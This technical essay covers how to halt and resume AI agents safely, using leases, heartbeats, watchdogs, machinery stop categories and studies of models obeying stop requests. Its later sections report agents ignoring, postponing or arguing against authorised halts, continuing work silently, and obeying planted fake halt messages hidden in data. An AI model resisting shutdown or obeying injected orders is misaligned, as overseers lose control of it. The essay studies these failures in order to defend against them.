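With a heartbeat every 5 seconds, there are 17,280 a day. If the network loses each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent halts after *k* consecutive misses, then

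*false halts per day ≈ 17,280 × pᵏ*

At a loss rate of 1%, halting after two missed heartbeats causes about 1.7 false halts a day, and halting after three causes about one every 58 days. But real losses come in bursts, because a restarting router or an overloaded server drops several messages in a row. The third column below keeps the overall loss rate at 1% but assumes a 50% chance that each lost heartbeat is followed by another.

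| Misses before halting | False halts, independent losses | False halts, losses in bursts | Time without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 a day | 43 a day | up to 10 seconds |
| 3 | 1 in 58 days | 22 a day | up to 15 seconds |
| 4 | 1 in 16 years | 11 a day | up to 20 seconds |

If losses are independent, requiring one more missed heartbeat before a halt makes false halts a hundred times rarer. With these bursts, it only halves them, so a company should measure how long its interruptions last before it chooses *k*. False halts also add up across agents. Even with independent losses, a hundred agents that each halt falsely once in 58 days produce 1.7 false halts a day, and a burst may halt them all at once.

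Deochake simulated 100 helpers whose heartbeats remained valid for three intervals. With 10% of heartbeats lost independently, services wrongly refused 0.15% of the helpers' attempts. It takes four losses in a row to exhaust the tolerance, and these explain refusals of only about 0.01% of attempts. Most of the other refusals probably come from start-up, since a helper that misses its first heartbeat has nothing to present. Issuing the first heartbeat with the credential would avoid those refusals.

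Sending heartbeats by two routes helps if the routes fail independently, but not if both run through the same broken router. Deochake also simulated agents that pass heartbeats on to randomly chosen peers. When each agent forwarded to three peers, about 11% of the agents had no connection to the source, and the rate of false refusals stayed at 10.8% no matter how few messages the network lost. With five peers, the rate fell to zero, even when the network lost 10% of messages.

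A false halt also does less harm if the agent can recover from it. Metere's wrapper pauses a program when its lease lapses and resumes it when a new one arrives, so a short interruption delays the work by seconds. If the wrapper killed the program instead, the same interruption could ruin the whole job.

### Silent, stuck or lying

A missing heartbeat shows that communication has failed, but not why. The agent may have crashed, or it may be paying invoices normally despite a broken connection. An agent can also send perfect heartbeats while doing no useful work or doing harm.

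*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for agents to report their condition to a status server, and distinguishes several of these cases. Each agent declares how often it will send heartbeats. If the server receives nothing for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent *unreachable*. An agent with a 10-second interval therefore gets 25 seconds, enough for one lost message and some delay.

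The heartbeat can carry a counter that rises whenever the agent completes a step, which lets the server detect an agent that is running but stuck. The server marks the agent *stalled* if a task is supposed to be in progress and the counter hasn't risen within the time the agent declared in advance. Waiting for a manager's approval doesn't count as stalling.

| Condition of the agent | What the server receives | What the protocol provides |
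|---|---|---|
| Crashed or cut off | Nothing | "Unreachable" after 2.5 intervals |
| Hung | Heartbeats with an unchanging counter | "Stalled" after the declared time |
| Repeating useless steps | Heartbeats with a rising counter | An optional time limit on the task |
| Compromised | Whatever the attacker chooses to send | Reports from other components, shown beside the agent's own |

Gosmar and colleagues recommend sending heartbeats from the agent's main work loop. A separate thread could keep sending them while the main loop is frozen. This is awkward for agents that make long tool calls. An agent that declared a 10-second heartbeat interval would appear unreachable 25 seconds into a ten-minute payment script, unless something else sent heartbeats for it. It could declare a longer interval, up to the protocol's limit of 300 seconds, but at that limit the server would need 12.5 minutes of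 silence to detect a crash. Shorter tool calls also solve this problem, because the main loop can send heartbeats between them.

A heartbeat can't reveal that an agent is compromised, because the agent can keep reporting good health indefinitely. Railways had a milder version of this problem when some drivers kept working the Sifa pedal while asleep. After serious accidents, the East German railway introduced a type of Sifa that required the driver to respond to a light that came on at random times and distances. A random challenge would detect a harness that sends heartbeats from a timer, but a compromised agent can answer challenges as well as a healthy one. The protocol therefore lets a guardrail or an operator mark an agent as quarantined, and the agent's own reports can't remove the mark.

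All of these are only labels that the server reports. The proposal, a first draft from October 2026, standardises them, but some other component has to stop the agent. An agent marked "unreachable" may still have a working connection to the payment service.

### The old worker may still be running

Suppose the invoice agent's lease expires and the supervisor gives the remaining invoices to a replacement. This is safe only if the first agent has stopped, which the expiry doesn't prove. The first agent may have checked its lease, found one second left, and then frozen because its computer was overloaded. When it resumes twenty seconds later, its next instruction is to pay invoice 84. It does so without checking the lease again, although the replacement may already have paid that invoice.

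Slow actions create the same gap without any freeze. If a 30-second payment starts with one second left on the lease, it goes through 29 seconds after the lease ends. The harness can refuse to start an action unless enough time remains to finish it, but this requires a reliable upper limit on how long the action takes.

Jarmak (2026) titles a section of *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* "A lease is not write authority". In Jarmak's example, the old worker is still running and, as far as it can tell, behaving correctly, because nobody has told it that it lost its authority. Only a fence at the target, which compares the worker's epoch with the current one, stops its outdated change. The replacement worker has the current epoch, but its change must still pass the normal checks.

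The payment service must therefore check current authority at the commit point. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) requires this because a process's promise to cooperate is not enough. If an agent was offline when its parent lost authority and later presents a permission that was once valid, then under the paper's rules the target rejects that permission at the agent's next action, however late the agent returns. Safety then doesn't depend on how fast news of a revocation travels. *Nexus* (2026) is a platform for running agents across cloud servers and personal devices. In six tests, a user's permission was withdrawn after the agent had read some data, and the platform blocked the write that followed each time.

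The replacement can also repeat work that the first agent finished. In *Nexus*, the new worker repeated six entries in each interrupted task. A journal of completed operations eliminated the repeats and added 0.933 seconds to an uninterrupted run. A journal can't prevent a second payment if the first agent fails after paying but before recording it, so the payment service also has to detect repeated requests.

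A lease that the target doesn't check still stops a healthy harness that has lost contact, which is probably the most common case.

### Who watches the watchdog

A *watchdog* is a component that acts when another stops sending signals, but it can also fail. Gosmar and colleagues suggest that monitors send their own heartbeats, and that if a monitor's heartbeats stop, the agents it was watching should face tighter restrictions. Another component must then check those heartbeats, and it can fail too. Expiring permissions end this regress because if the last supervisor in the chain fails, it stops renewing permissions and the agents stop.

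The more dangerous failure is a supervisor that keeps renewing leases without checking anything. This could happen if a timer keeps sending renewals after the policy checker has crashed. One precaution is to require the checker to pass a test before each renewal, by approving a sample payment that the policy allows and refusing one that it forbids.

The watchdog on the agent's side needs protection as well. Metere's wrapper runs under the same user account as the job, so that sites can install it without an administrator. Anything with that account's permissions can stop the wrapper, and the program then continues without a lease. The coordinators eventually expel the node, and any step that requests permission fails, but nothing pauses the program. Running the wrapper under a separate account prevents this but requires an administrator's help, which the design is meant to avoid.

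### Clocks

Lease systems depend on clocks instead of the network. In Deochake's scheme, a service whose clock runs ahead overestimates the age of heartbeats and refuses agents too early. A clock that runs behind is more dangerous because it makes old heartbeats look fresh. A 30-second lag increased the longest time a helper could continue after its parent's death from 40 seconds to 70.

Metere avoids comparing clocks on different machines. The node measures its lease on a *monotonic* clock, which only counts forward and ignores corrections to the time of day, so only the clock's speed matters. An ordinary quartz clock that is wrong by 20 parts per million drifts 0.2 milliseconds over a ten-second lease, which even a small margin covers. Suspended computers are a bigger problem because the usual monotonic clock on Linux stops while the machine sleeps. When an agent wakes after an hour, its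 lease can still have several seconds left, which is another reason for the target to check.

### One renewal service for everyone

If every agent renews its lease at the same service, they all halt when that service fails. Running several coordinators reduces this risk. In Metere's simulation of 16 processes and four coordinators, killing one coordinator paused no processes, but killing two paused all 16 after 3.2 seconds.

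A service can also fail by being slow. In another of Metere's runs, all the processes on a machine shared one hardware device that signed their heartbeats. The device could make about 20 signatures a second, and the system discarded requests that had waited longer than a second. When about 28 processes had to renew at the same moment, eight of them paused for about a second. The device was working normally and could have handled the same requests if they had been spread over two seconds. Agents should therefore renew at staggered times and well before their leases end, so that a failed attempt leaves time for another.

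Longer leases help agents keep working through an outage but also let them run longer without supervision. Treating a brief lapse differently from a long absence can ease this conflict. Metere's nodes pause as soon as their leases lapse, but the coordinators permanently expel a node only after it has gone a set number of entries in their shared record without renewing. The coordinators normally add one entry a second. If so many coordinators are down that they can't add entries, the count stops too, so the outage pauses every node but expels none.

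## What counts as a safe halt

When a lease runs out, the agent stops wherever it is in its work. The invoice agent might stop between two invoices, which does no harm, or between a payment and its ledger entry, which risks a double payment. A *safe state* is one in which the system can remain without causing unacceptable harm, and a *safe halt* is a stop that brings the system into such a state. The EU AI Act also expects high-risk systems to stop this way. Some states are safe only for a while. Suppliers will hardly notice if the company holds their invoices over a weekend, but some may stop delivering after a month.

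### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The robot maker Universal Robots explains them in plain words in *Stop Categories*, a page of its manual. Each category has a rough counterpart in software.

| Category | What the machine does | Counterpart for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once | Kill the harness and revoke every credential |
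| 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | Run a closing routine, then kill the harness and revoke whatever credentials remain |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps power | Pause the run, with its logins and its place intact |

Even a category 0 stop takes time, because a heavy machine keeps moving after its power is cut. Schneider Electric warns people to stay out of the working area until the machine has stopped moving. Similarly, after an agent stops, a payment service keeps processing any of the agent's requests that it has already accepted.

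wenglor's *Stop Category*, from a maker of sensors, rules out category 2 for stopping in the event of danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. The likely reason is that a drive with power can start moving again. A paused agent with valid logins can also start again, through a bug or a stray click. A pause therefore suits a question about invoice 83, but not a suspicion that somebody has taken over the agent.

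Category 0 is the most drastic stop, but not always the safest. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* leaves the choice of category to each machine's risk assessment, and Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, give a case where cutting power could injure someone. A care robot is moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair when its operators lose confidence in it. Eide and Holt therefore separate withdrawing a robot's authority from physically stopping it. The robot immediately loses its general permission to work, but keeps a narrow permission to slow down, return the patient to a supported position and ask a qualified person to take over. If nobody takes over within a set time, it makes a category 1 or 2 stop. Category 0 remains available for emergencies such as a collision. Eide and Holt have not tested this protocol, and they leave open how long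 each step may take, which is probably the hardest part to decide.

### Stopping in a live lane

In automated driving, the safe state is called a *minimal risk condition*. A typical example is a car parked at the roadside. Braking to a halt may not achieve it, because stopping can be very risky in a tunnel or in the left lane of a motorway (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*).

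Suppose a car with a failing main computer needs 20 seconds to reach the hard shoulder, while a car that stops in its lane would stand there for two hours. The stationary car is exposed to danger for 360 times as long. If we ignore the risk on the shoulder, driving on is safer unless each second of impaired driving is more than 360 times as dangerous as each second of standing in traffic. Driving might be that dangerous for a car that has lost all its sensors, so that car should probably brake where it is.

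On 31 March 2026, over a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze in Wuhan, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). According to Caixin Global (2026), a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops. If so, the fallback worked as intended but was badly designed. The Republic describes passengers who were afraid to get out in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, although Wang (2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting the stationary taxis from behind. The number of taxis made the problem worse, because a city can clear one stalled taxi much faster than a hundred.

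A car can pull over only if it can still drive a little. Törngren and colleagues therefore add a backup control channel, which takes over when the main one has a critical error. The backup can perform only a few manoeuvres, such as making an emergency stop or pulling over, and is simple enough for engineers to predict its behaviour.

Regulators are still working out how much the stopping place matters. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Two months earlier, the engineers' association SAE had noted in a comment, *ADS* (2026), that the draft would make manufacturers report a failure to reach the required condition, but not a case in which the car reached it in an unsafe place. A second SAE proposal, *ADS guidance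 and interpretation* (2026), would make clear that driverless systems must aim to stop in a safe location.

### From which states can a robot stop safely?

A humanoid robot falls over if someone cuts its power. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, replaced the power cut with a *fallback controller*, a separate program that brings the robot to an upright stance with both feet on the ground. They then studied which states the robot can safely stop from. For a robot in state *x*, they define

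*V(x) = the probability that the fallback reaches the stance in time, with no fall, forbidden collision or overextended joint on the way*

A state is *stoppable* if *V(x)* is at or above a threshold the designers choose. Which states are stoppable depends on the fallback as well as the robot, so a better fallback makes more states stoppable.

Nobody can calculate this set exactly for a robot with 29 joints, and finding it by trial would wreck the robot, so Sun and colleagues used simulation. Their Unitree G1 takes an object from a conveyor cart, carries it to another area and puts it down. They sampled moments from runs of this task, simulated the fallback from each one, and trained a neural network to predict whether the stop would end safely. Most moments are easy to classify, so their method, PRISM, starts with three runs, adds three at a time, and samples most densely where the network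 has been making mistakes.

| Training data | Labelled moments | Safe moments recognised | Unsafe moments recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, PRISM, 54 runs | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation, even sampling, 30 runs | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulation, even sampling, 54 runs | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Real robot, PRISM, 33 runs | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real robot, even sampling, 33 runs | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

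PRISM thus nearly matches even sampling with about 40% fewer labels, but on the real robot it raises a false alarm in three of every ten safe moments. That test used five new runs and simulated the stops, starting from states the real robot had been in.

When Sun and colleagues sampled moments evenly across the real robot's task, about 35% were unsafe to stop in. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. When a stop was unsafe in simulation, the robot typically stayed standing but its arms hit something on the way to the final pose, because the fallback controller has no information about the surroundings.

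The network is also less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. When the floor had more friction, the share of unsafe moments it recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. At a very cautious setting, it recognised 99.4% of unsafe moments but only 62% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that a rate above 99% satisfies SIL 2, a reliability level in industrial safety standards. That claim goes too far, because the figure comes from simulation and the real robot's rate was 94.1%.

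Such a monitor could stop the robot before it enters a state from which it can't stop safely. But a robot that has to reach into a cart enters such states on every run, so the monitor would block the task until somebody improved the fallback. Sun and colleagues suggest using the failures it finds to make that improvement.

In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish reacting to a known problem from keeping a safe fallback available in advance. They find that vehicle designers mostly react to internal faults. The invoice agent's harness can easily plan ahead by checking before each payment that the ledger is accepting entries. If it isn't, the harness shouldn't start the payment, because a stop just afterward couldn't end safely.

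### Three moments in the invoice run

There are four basic ways to deal with interrupted work:

- Freezing leaves everything as it is.
- Finishing the smallest safe unit completes the shortest series of steps that leaves the records consistent, such as a payment and its ledger entry.
- Rolling back restores an earlier saved state.
- Compensating adds a new action to offset an effect that can't be withdrawn, such as requesting a refund.

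The right choice depends on when the stop arrives. Suppose the agent also has to carry out a *database migration*, a change to a database's structure. It has converted 120 of the ledger's 200 supplier accounts to a new format when someone presses Stop.

| | Before payment | After payment, before the ledger entry | During the migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Safe for a while | Unsafe, because the ledger omits a payment | Unsafe, because the ledger may be locked or in two formats |
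| Finish the smallest unit | Nothing to finish | Best choice: write one entry | Works only if the ledger can run in both formats for a time |
| Roll back | Discard the prepared request | Harmful, because it can erase the agent's note of the payment | Best choice, if someone has prepared for it |
| Compensate | Nothing to offset | Only if the payment was wrong | Repair entries that other programs made in the meantime |

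Rolling an agent back after a payment is worse than doing nothing, because it returns the agent to its state before the payment while the supplier keeps the money. Refunding the payment doesn't help either if the company owed the money.

In the migration, the effect of a stop depends on how the agent grouped its changes. A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database applies all together or not at all. If the whole migration is one transaction, a category 0 stop, which kills the agent's connection, makes the database undo all 120 conversions. A category 2 stop, which pauses the agent, is more dangerous because the open transaction can lock other programs out of the ledger until the pause ends.

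If the agent instead saves each conversion separately, killing it leaves 120 accounts in the new format and 80 in the old. Somebody then needs a tested script that reverses the changes, or a backup. Restoring a backup also erases whatever staff have entered since it was made. A rollback can also be technically possible but no longer acceptable, because others have already used the results. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) mentions a system called DART that decides when a rollback is no longer acceptable for this reason.

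Most of these options require preparation. To finish the smallest unit, the harness needs its closing routine and a record of the payment. Rollback needs a transaction, a backup or a reversing script before the migration begins. Compensation needs an agreed route for refunds, and often some judgement about the case.

Compensation is the only step that might need a working model, for example to draft a letter to a supplier whose account the helper mixed up. That letter can usually wait for a person. The urgent steps in this example don't need the model, which matters because the model may be unavailable or may be the reason for the stop.

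### When "finish safely" becomes "finish the task"

An agent could use permission to close the work safely as a loophole to keep working. If the harness asks it to end the payment run safely, the agent might reply that a half-paid batch is inconsistent, that the remaining suppliers will charge late fees, and that the safest course is therefore to pay them all. Each of these points could be true. Any design that lets the agent decide what counts as safe has this loophole.

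A fixed list of closing actions removes that decision from the agent. For the invoice run, the harness may record a payment that has gone through, withdraw requests that the payment service hasn't captured, stop the helper and save its place. It may not start a payment, however good the argument for it. The company must also set the size of a safe unit beforehand, or the agent could define all 200 payments as one unit.

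A time limit keeps a closing routine from hanging indefinitely, but it wouldn't be enough by itself. At thirty seconds per invoice, a five-minute limit would allow ten more payments. When the time runs out, the harness should cut off the remaining access and notify a person of any incomplete closing actions. Similarly, a car that can't reach the shoulder should brake in its lane.

Ordinary code should carry out the list, using the harness's log rather than the agent's account. Nobody can persuade this code to make another payment, and it still runs when the model's provider is down. But it handles only the cases its programmer foresaw, which is much the same reason the humanoid's arms hit nearby objects.

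Some closing actions are too complex for a list. Keeping a robot upright, for example, takes continuous control, and the fallback that Sun and colleagues used is a trained controller. It was trained only to reach the final stance, and keeping it separate from the controller that performs the task preserves most of the protection.

With all these limits in place, the objection is much weaker for invoices. It is still serious for work where nobody can list the safe endings in advance, such as negotiating with an upset customer. In those cases, it is better to hold the agent's messages and have a person take over.

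### Reset and resumption

A person should reset the stop, and only after finding out why it happened. If a clerk pressed the button by accident, the same clerk can release it a minute later. If the list of bank accounts was wrong, someone has to correct it first. For serious cases, Eide and Holt propose restoring the system's authority gradually. At first the system only suggests actions, and people confirm each one that matters. It then works under full supervision for a set period, and regains its authority after an audit of the cause and the repair. They argue that without a credible way to restore the system, operators have a reason to hide faults.

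According to Control Design, the US machinery standard NFPA 79 requires a reset to the initial state after a category 0 stop. A killed agent should likewise start as a fresh process and use saved records to work out where it left off. These records need to include each invoice's status, each payment request's identifier, the approvals given and used, and the reason for the stop.

Khan sets out what a framework should guarantee when work resumes, as a contract with six properties:

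| Property | What it means for the invoice run |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | Work continues from the last saved point, not from invoice 1 |
| Effect exactly-once | No payment goes out twice, whatever the sequence of stops and crashes |
| Fork determinism | If a manager deliberately reopens a decision and answers differently, the new answer applies |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save a malformed record |
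| Consume-once | One approval permits one continuation |
| Recovery determinism | Identical records always lead to the same choice of what to skip and what to repeat |

A program checked every reachable state of a reference model, about 7.4 million in the largest version, and found no violation. A separate proof covers models of any size. Both results apply to the model, not to any product. A framework that never resumed would also satisfy all six properties, so Khan also requires that the run eventually complete. One framework, pydantic-graph, repeated nothing after a crash in the middle of a step, but only because it couldn't resume.

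Consume-once and fork determinism can conflict. Suppose a manager has approved invoice 83 and a second, identical approval arrives. The framework should ignore it if the network resent the first one, but obey it if the manager wants to run that step again as a separate branch. Khan proves that no program, even one that chooses at random, can handle both cases correctly if nothing distinguishes the two messages. Each answer therefore needs a marker, such as a serial number, that separates a repeat from a new decision.

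The frameworks Khan tested fell short of the contract in several ways besides repeating finished work. When LangGraph received a "yes" and later a "no" for the same saved point, it stored the "no" but acted on the "yes" again. It also let several processes use one approval at the same time. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in shared storage before any step runs, so only one can proceed. A payment service that blocks duplicates would prevent duplicate payments, but the approval trail would still be wrong if two processes had used the same approval.

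### Assumptions that no longer hold

An agent that resumes exactly where it left off can still make a mistake, because circumstances may have changed while it was stopped. Over a weekend, for example, a supplier may have changed banks, or a colleague may have paid invoice 84 by hand.

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave six models from 2025 a set of 165 web tasks, on sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. About 60% of the way through each task, they interrupted the agent with a changed instruction that added, corrected or withdrew a detail. Like a stop order, these changes required the agent to reconcile half-finished work with new facts.

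When the interruption added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and Mistral Large 3 about 23%. Most of the successes came within the first ten actions. The comparison runs never received the new instruction, so these figures don't show how much of the failure was due to the interruption and how much to the ordinary difficulty of the tasks. Current models would probably do better.

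In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave a different starting point. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and had the map recalculate before answering. Zou and colleagues conclude that even capable agents often continue with outdated assumptions.

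The invoice agent could make the same mistake with a payment request that already contains the old bank account. Telling the model about the change may not be enough, so the harness should resume in a fixed order:

1. Compare the ledger with the payment service's own records, and correct any differences.
2. Discard every prepared request and every approval that has lapsed.
3. Read the supplier list, due dates and current permissions again.
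4. Give the model an accurate account of what it did before the stop and what has changed since.
5. Have a person check the first few payments.

Ordinary code can do most of the first three steps before the model makes any new decision. If the payment service's records are unavailable, the harness should leave the stop in place, because it can't determine which suppliers the company has already paid.

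## Whether language models obey a request to stop

An agent that stops when asked can often leave its work in better order than one that its harness cuts off. Since 2025, researchers have tested how often language models obey stop requests, and the results range from 0% to 100%. The models differ a great deal, and so do the tests, which often measure different things under the same name.

### Noticing, believing, stopping and preventing

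If the finance department's stop order reaches the invoice agent as text, the agent could fail in four ways, each of which a test could measure.

| What a test can measure | How the invoice agent could fail |
|---|---|
| Whether it notices the request | It reads a payment confirmation and skips the stop order below it |
| Whether it believes the request is authorised | It takes the order for a fraudster's trick |
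| Whether it stops | It accepts the order as genuine and pays invoice 84 anyway |
| Whether it tries to prevent the stop | It tampers with the program that would halt it, or talks the finance department out of pressing Stop |

A test that records only whether the agent carried on doesn't show whether it overlooked the request, disbelieved it or disobeyed it. These failures need different remedies, such as a more visible channel if the agent overlooked the request, or a way to check the sender if it disbelieved the request. The most dangerous failure is when the agent tries to prevent the stop, because an enforced stop still works on an agent that ignores a message but may not work on one that attacks the controls.

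Researchers use the term *shutdown resistance* broadly. Here it means any behaviour that delays, refuses or prevents an authorised stop, whatever its cause. A high rate of resistance therefore doesn't by itself show that a model was trying to stay switched on.

### Halts that agents noticed and ignored

In a June 2026 study, Munirathinam tested a server's "halt" message on agents that had logged in to check the server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs. After an agent's first or second command, a notice told it to issue no more commands and report back. The notice appeared either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation.

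| Models and place of the notice | Runs | Mentioned the halt | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, command output | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, conversation | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, second experiment, command output | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, second experiment, command output | 20 | 19 | 16 |

In the first experiment, none of the 40 runs stopped. The agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the check. When the notice was in the conversation, they tended to finish the job and write the summary before mentioning the halt, sometimes with an apology. Moving the message to a more visible place got the agents to notice it, but they still did not stop.

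Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of the runs with a halt and completed all ten runs without one, so the halt caused the stops. With only 20 halt runs per model, the true stopping rate could be from 56% to 94% for Gemini and from 0% to 17% for GPT-4o-mini. The two OpenAI models date from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, so these figures are not a good guide to current models.

Having started a task evidently doesn't affect every model's obedience in the same way. Munirathinam also tested a notice at login that asked agents not to begin. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs, but Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew in only 11 of 20, so it obeyed less often at login than mid-task. However, the samples are small, and the two notices had different wording.

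In a further test, an interceptor in the harness watched the tool results for the halt marker and ended the loop as soon as one appeared. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, as expected from a design that gives the model no further turn in which to decide. The test also showed that the interceptor had no technical failures with six real models and never fired in 60 runs without a halt. When the same models had to stop themselves, they did so in 28 of 120 runs, and 20 of those 28 were Gemini's.

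### 63,000 interrupted tasks

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues tested newer models on a much larger scale in *ShutdownMod*. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway through the job, added a stop request and gave it to a model to continue. The test never carried out the task commands the model proposed.

The recordings came from three collections: SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix reported bugs in open-source software; Terminal-Bench 2, in which they do varied jobs on a command line; and SWE-chat, which contains real developers' sessions with coding agents. Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks or sessions from each collection, wrote six stop requests, inserted each request at ten points, and tested seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests.

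One request was a plain order to stop. Each of the others gave a reason: a human overseer wanted an emergency halt, a production system was down and needed the resources, a scheduler had issued a shutdown signal, the team had cancelled the task, or the agent had used 95% of its token budget. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for the request's signature to be checked.

The signature check works like this:

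1. At the start, the agent's instructions include a short code that identifies the trusted operator's key.
2. The operator signs the stop request with that key. The signature also covers the identity of the task and the time, so nobody can take a stop order meant for one task and pass it off as an order for another.
3. If the agent asks for a check, a program outside its workspace tests the signature and reports the result.
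4. The agent must still decide whether to stop.

The percentages below show non-compliance, meaning that the agent postponed, refused or proposed more work on the task.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
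| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

These results are far better than those from 2024's models, but still not good enough to rely on for anything dangerous. At the Terminal-Bench average, about four of every 100 agents told to stop would keep working or argue.

The table also understates the failures because Biyani and colleagues separately counted replies that contained neither a valid stop nor any work. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek registered a stop in only 71.5% of its replies, and 20% fell into this unclear group. The practical effect of an unclear reply depends on the harness, which fails closed if it treats the reply as consent to stop, but not if it asks the model for its next step.

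In 83% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench and 71% of those on Terminal-Bench, the agent issued more task commands without indicating that it had decided to postpone or refuse. An operator who looks only for explicit refusals would miss most non-compliant replies on these two benchmarks. In SWE-chat, however, about 70% of non-compliant replies were explicit postponements or refusals.

The wording of the request affected how often models disobeyed, though no single wording had the worst results in every case. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen disobeyed 27% of the production-incident requests and 2% of the task cancellations. Across all seven models, cancellations were disobeyed least often in each of the three collections. That makes sense if the agent is mainly trying to finish its task, since a cancelled task no longer needs finishing.

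The timing of the request also mattered. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last, and replies claiming the work was nearly done became more common. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked around the middle and fell towards the end, as fewer replies prioritized the task or described it as nearly finished. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench instead fell from 21.6% in the first tenth to 2.9% in the last, mostly as it called fewer requests suspicious.

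Biyani and colleagues also gave 19 models only the plain, unsigned order on 50 SWE-bench tasks each. Fifteen of the models failed to comply in 10% of tasks or fewer. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 44%, while Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 complied every time, so a company can't infer one model's behaviour from that of another by the same developer. A single request is a weak test, however, because Kimi K3 failed to comply in 4% of these tasks but failed to stop in 46% of SWE-bench runs when an unsigned request mentioned the token budget.

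### What the signature changed

Before adding signatures, Biyani and colleagues ran the same six requests as plain text on the two benchmarks, with 300 runs per model on each. They report that non-compliance on Terminal-Bench fell from 47.5% without the signature system to 11.7% with it for Qwen, from 29.1% to 3.9% for Kimi, and from 23.0% to 0% for Fable 5.

Those pairs exaggerate the improvement. In the unsigned runs, every reply that didn't register a stop counted as non-compliance, including the unclear ones that the signed runs put in a separate group. The fairer comparison is the share of replies in each condition that did not register a stop:

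| Model | SWE-bench, signed | SWE-bench, unsigned | Terminal-Bench, signed | Terminal-Bench, unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.6% | 8.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.4% | 16.0% | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.7% | 11.0% | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.8% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.0% |

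Counted this way, most models still did better with the signature system, but Qwen's failures fell by about half, rather than by three-quarters as in the published figures. DeepSeek did much worse on Terminal-Bench, most likely because the signature system added rules about how to reply that DeepSeek often didn't follow.

Signature checks can't account for all of the improvement. GPT-5.6-Sol requested a check in few of its Terminal-Bench runs (about 7% ended with a confirmed signature) but stopped in 99.7% of them. The signed requests also included a line describing them as signed operator directives, which may have been enough to make some models stop. That line alone shouldn't be enough, because a forger can write it too.

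Some agents confirmed that the request was genuine and still didn't stop. In SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant replies came after a successful check, but agents checked successfully in 73.6% of all tests. Non-compliance was therefore less common after a successful check, at about 1.1%, than otherwise, at about 2.0%. On Terminal-Bench, the rates were about 0.9% and 6.0%. Checking may not have caused the difference, because agents chose whether to check, and those already inclined to stop may also have been more inclined to check.

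A signature lets an agent confirm who sent a stop order, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will put the order ahead of its task. Kimi, for example, verified one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". The invoice agent could likewise confirm that the stop came from the finance department and still decide to finish the batch first.

### Stopping when nobody with authority asked

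An agent can also fail by obeying too readily. A dishonest supplier could print "emergency halt" on an invoice, and if the helper or the main agent treated that as an order, payments to the other 199 suppliers would stop.

Biyani and colleagues tested this by hiding the overseer's emergency-halt message in data that agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks, such as spreadsheets, program code and database results. Each model was given 32 planted requests, with no signature system in place. The table compares these runs with the unsigned runs in which the same message was a genuine request.

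| Model | Genuine request not obeyed | Planted request obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 5 of 32 |
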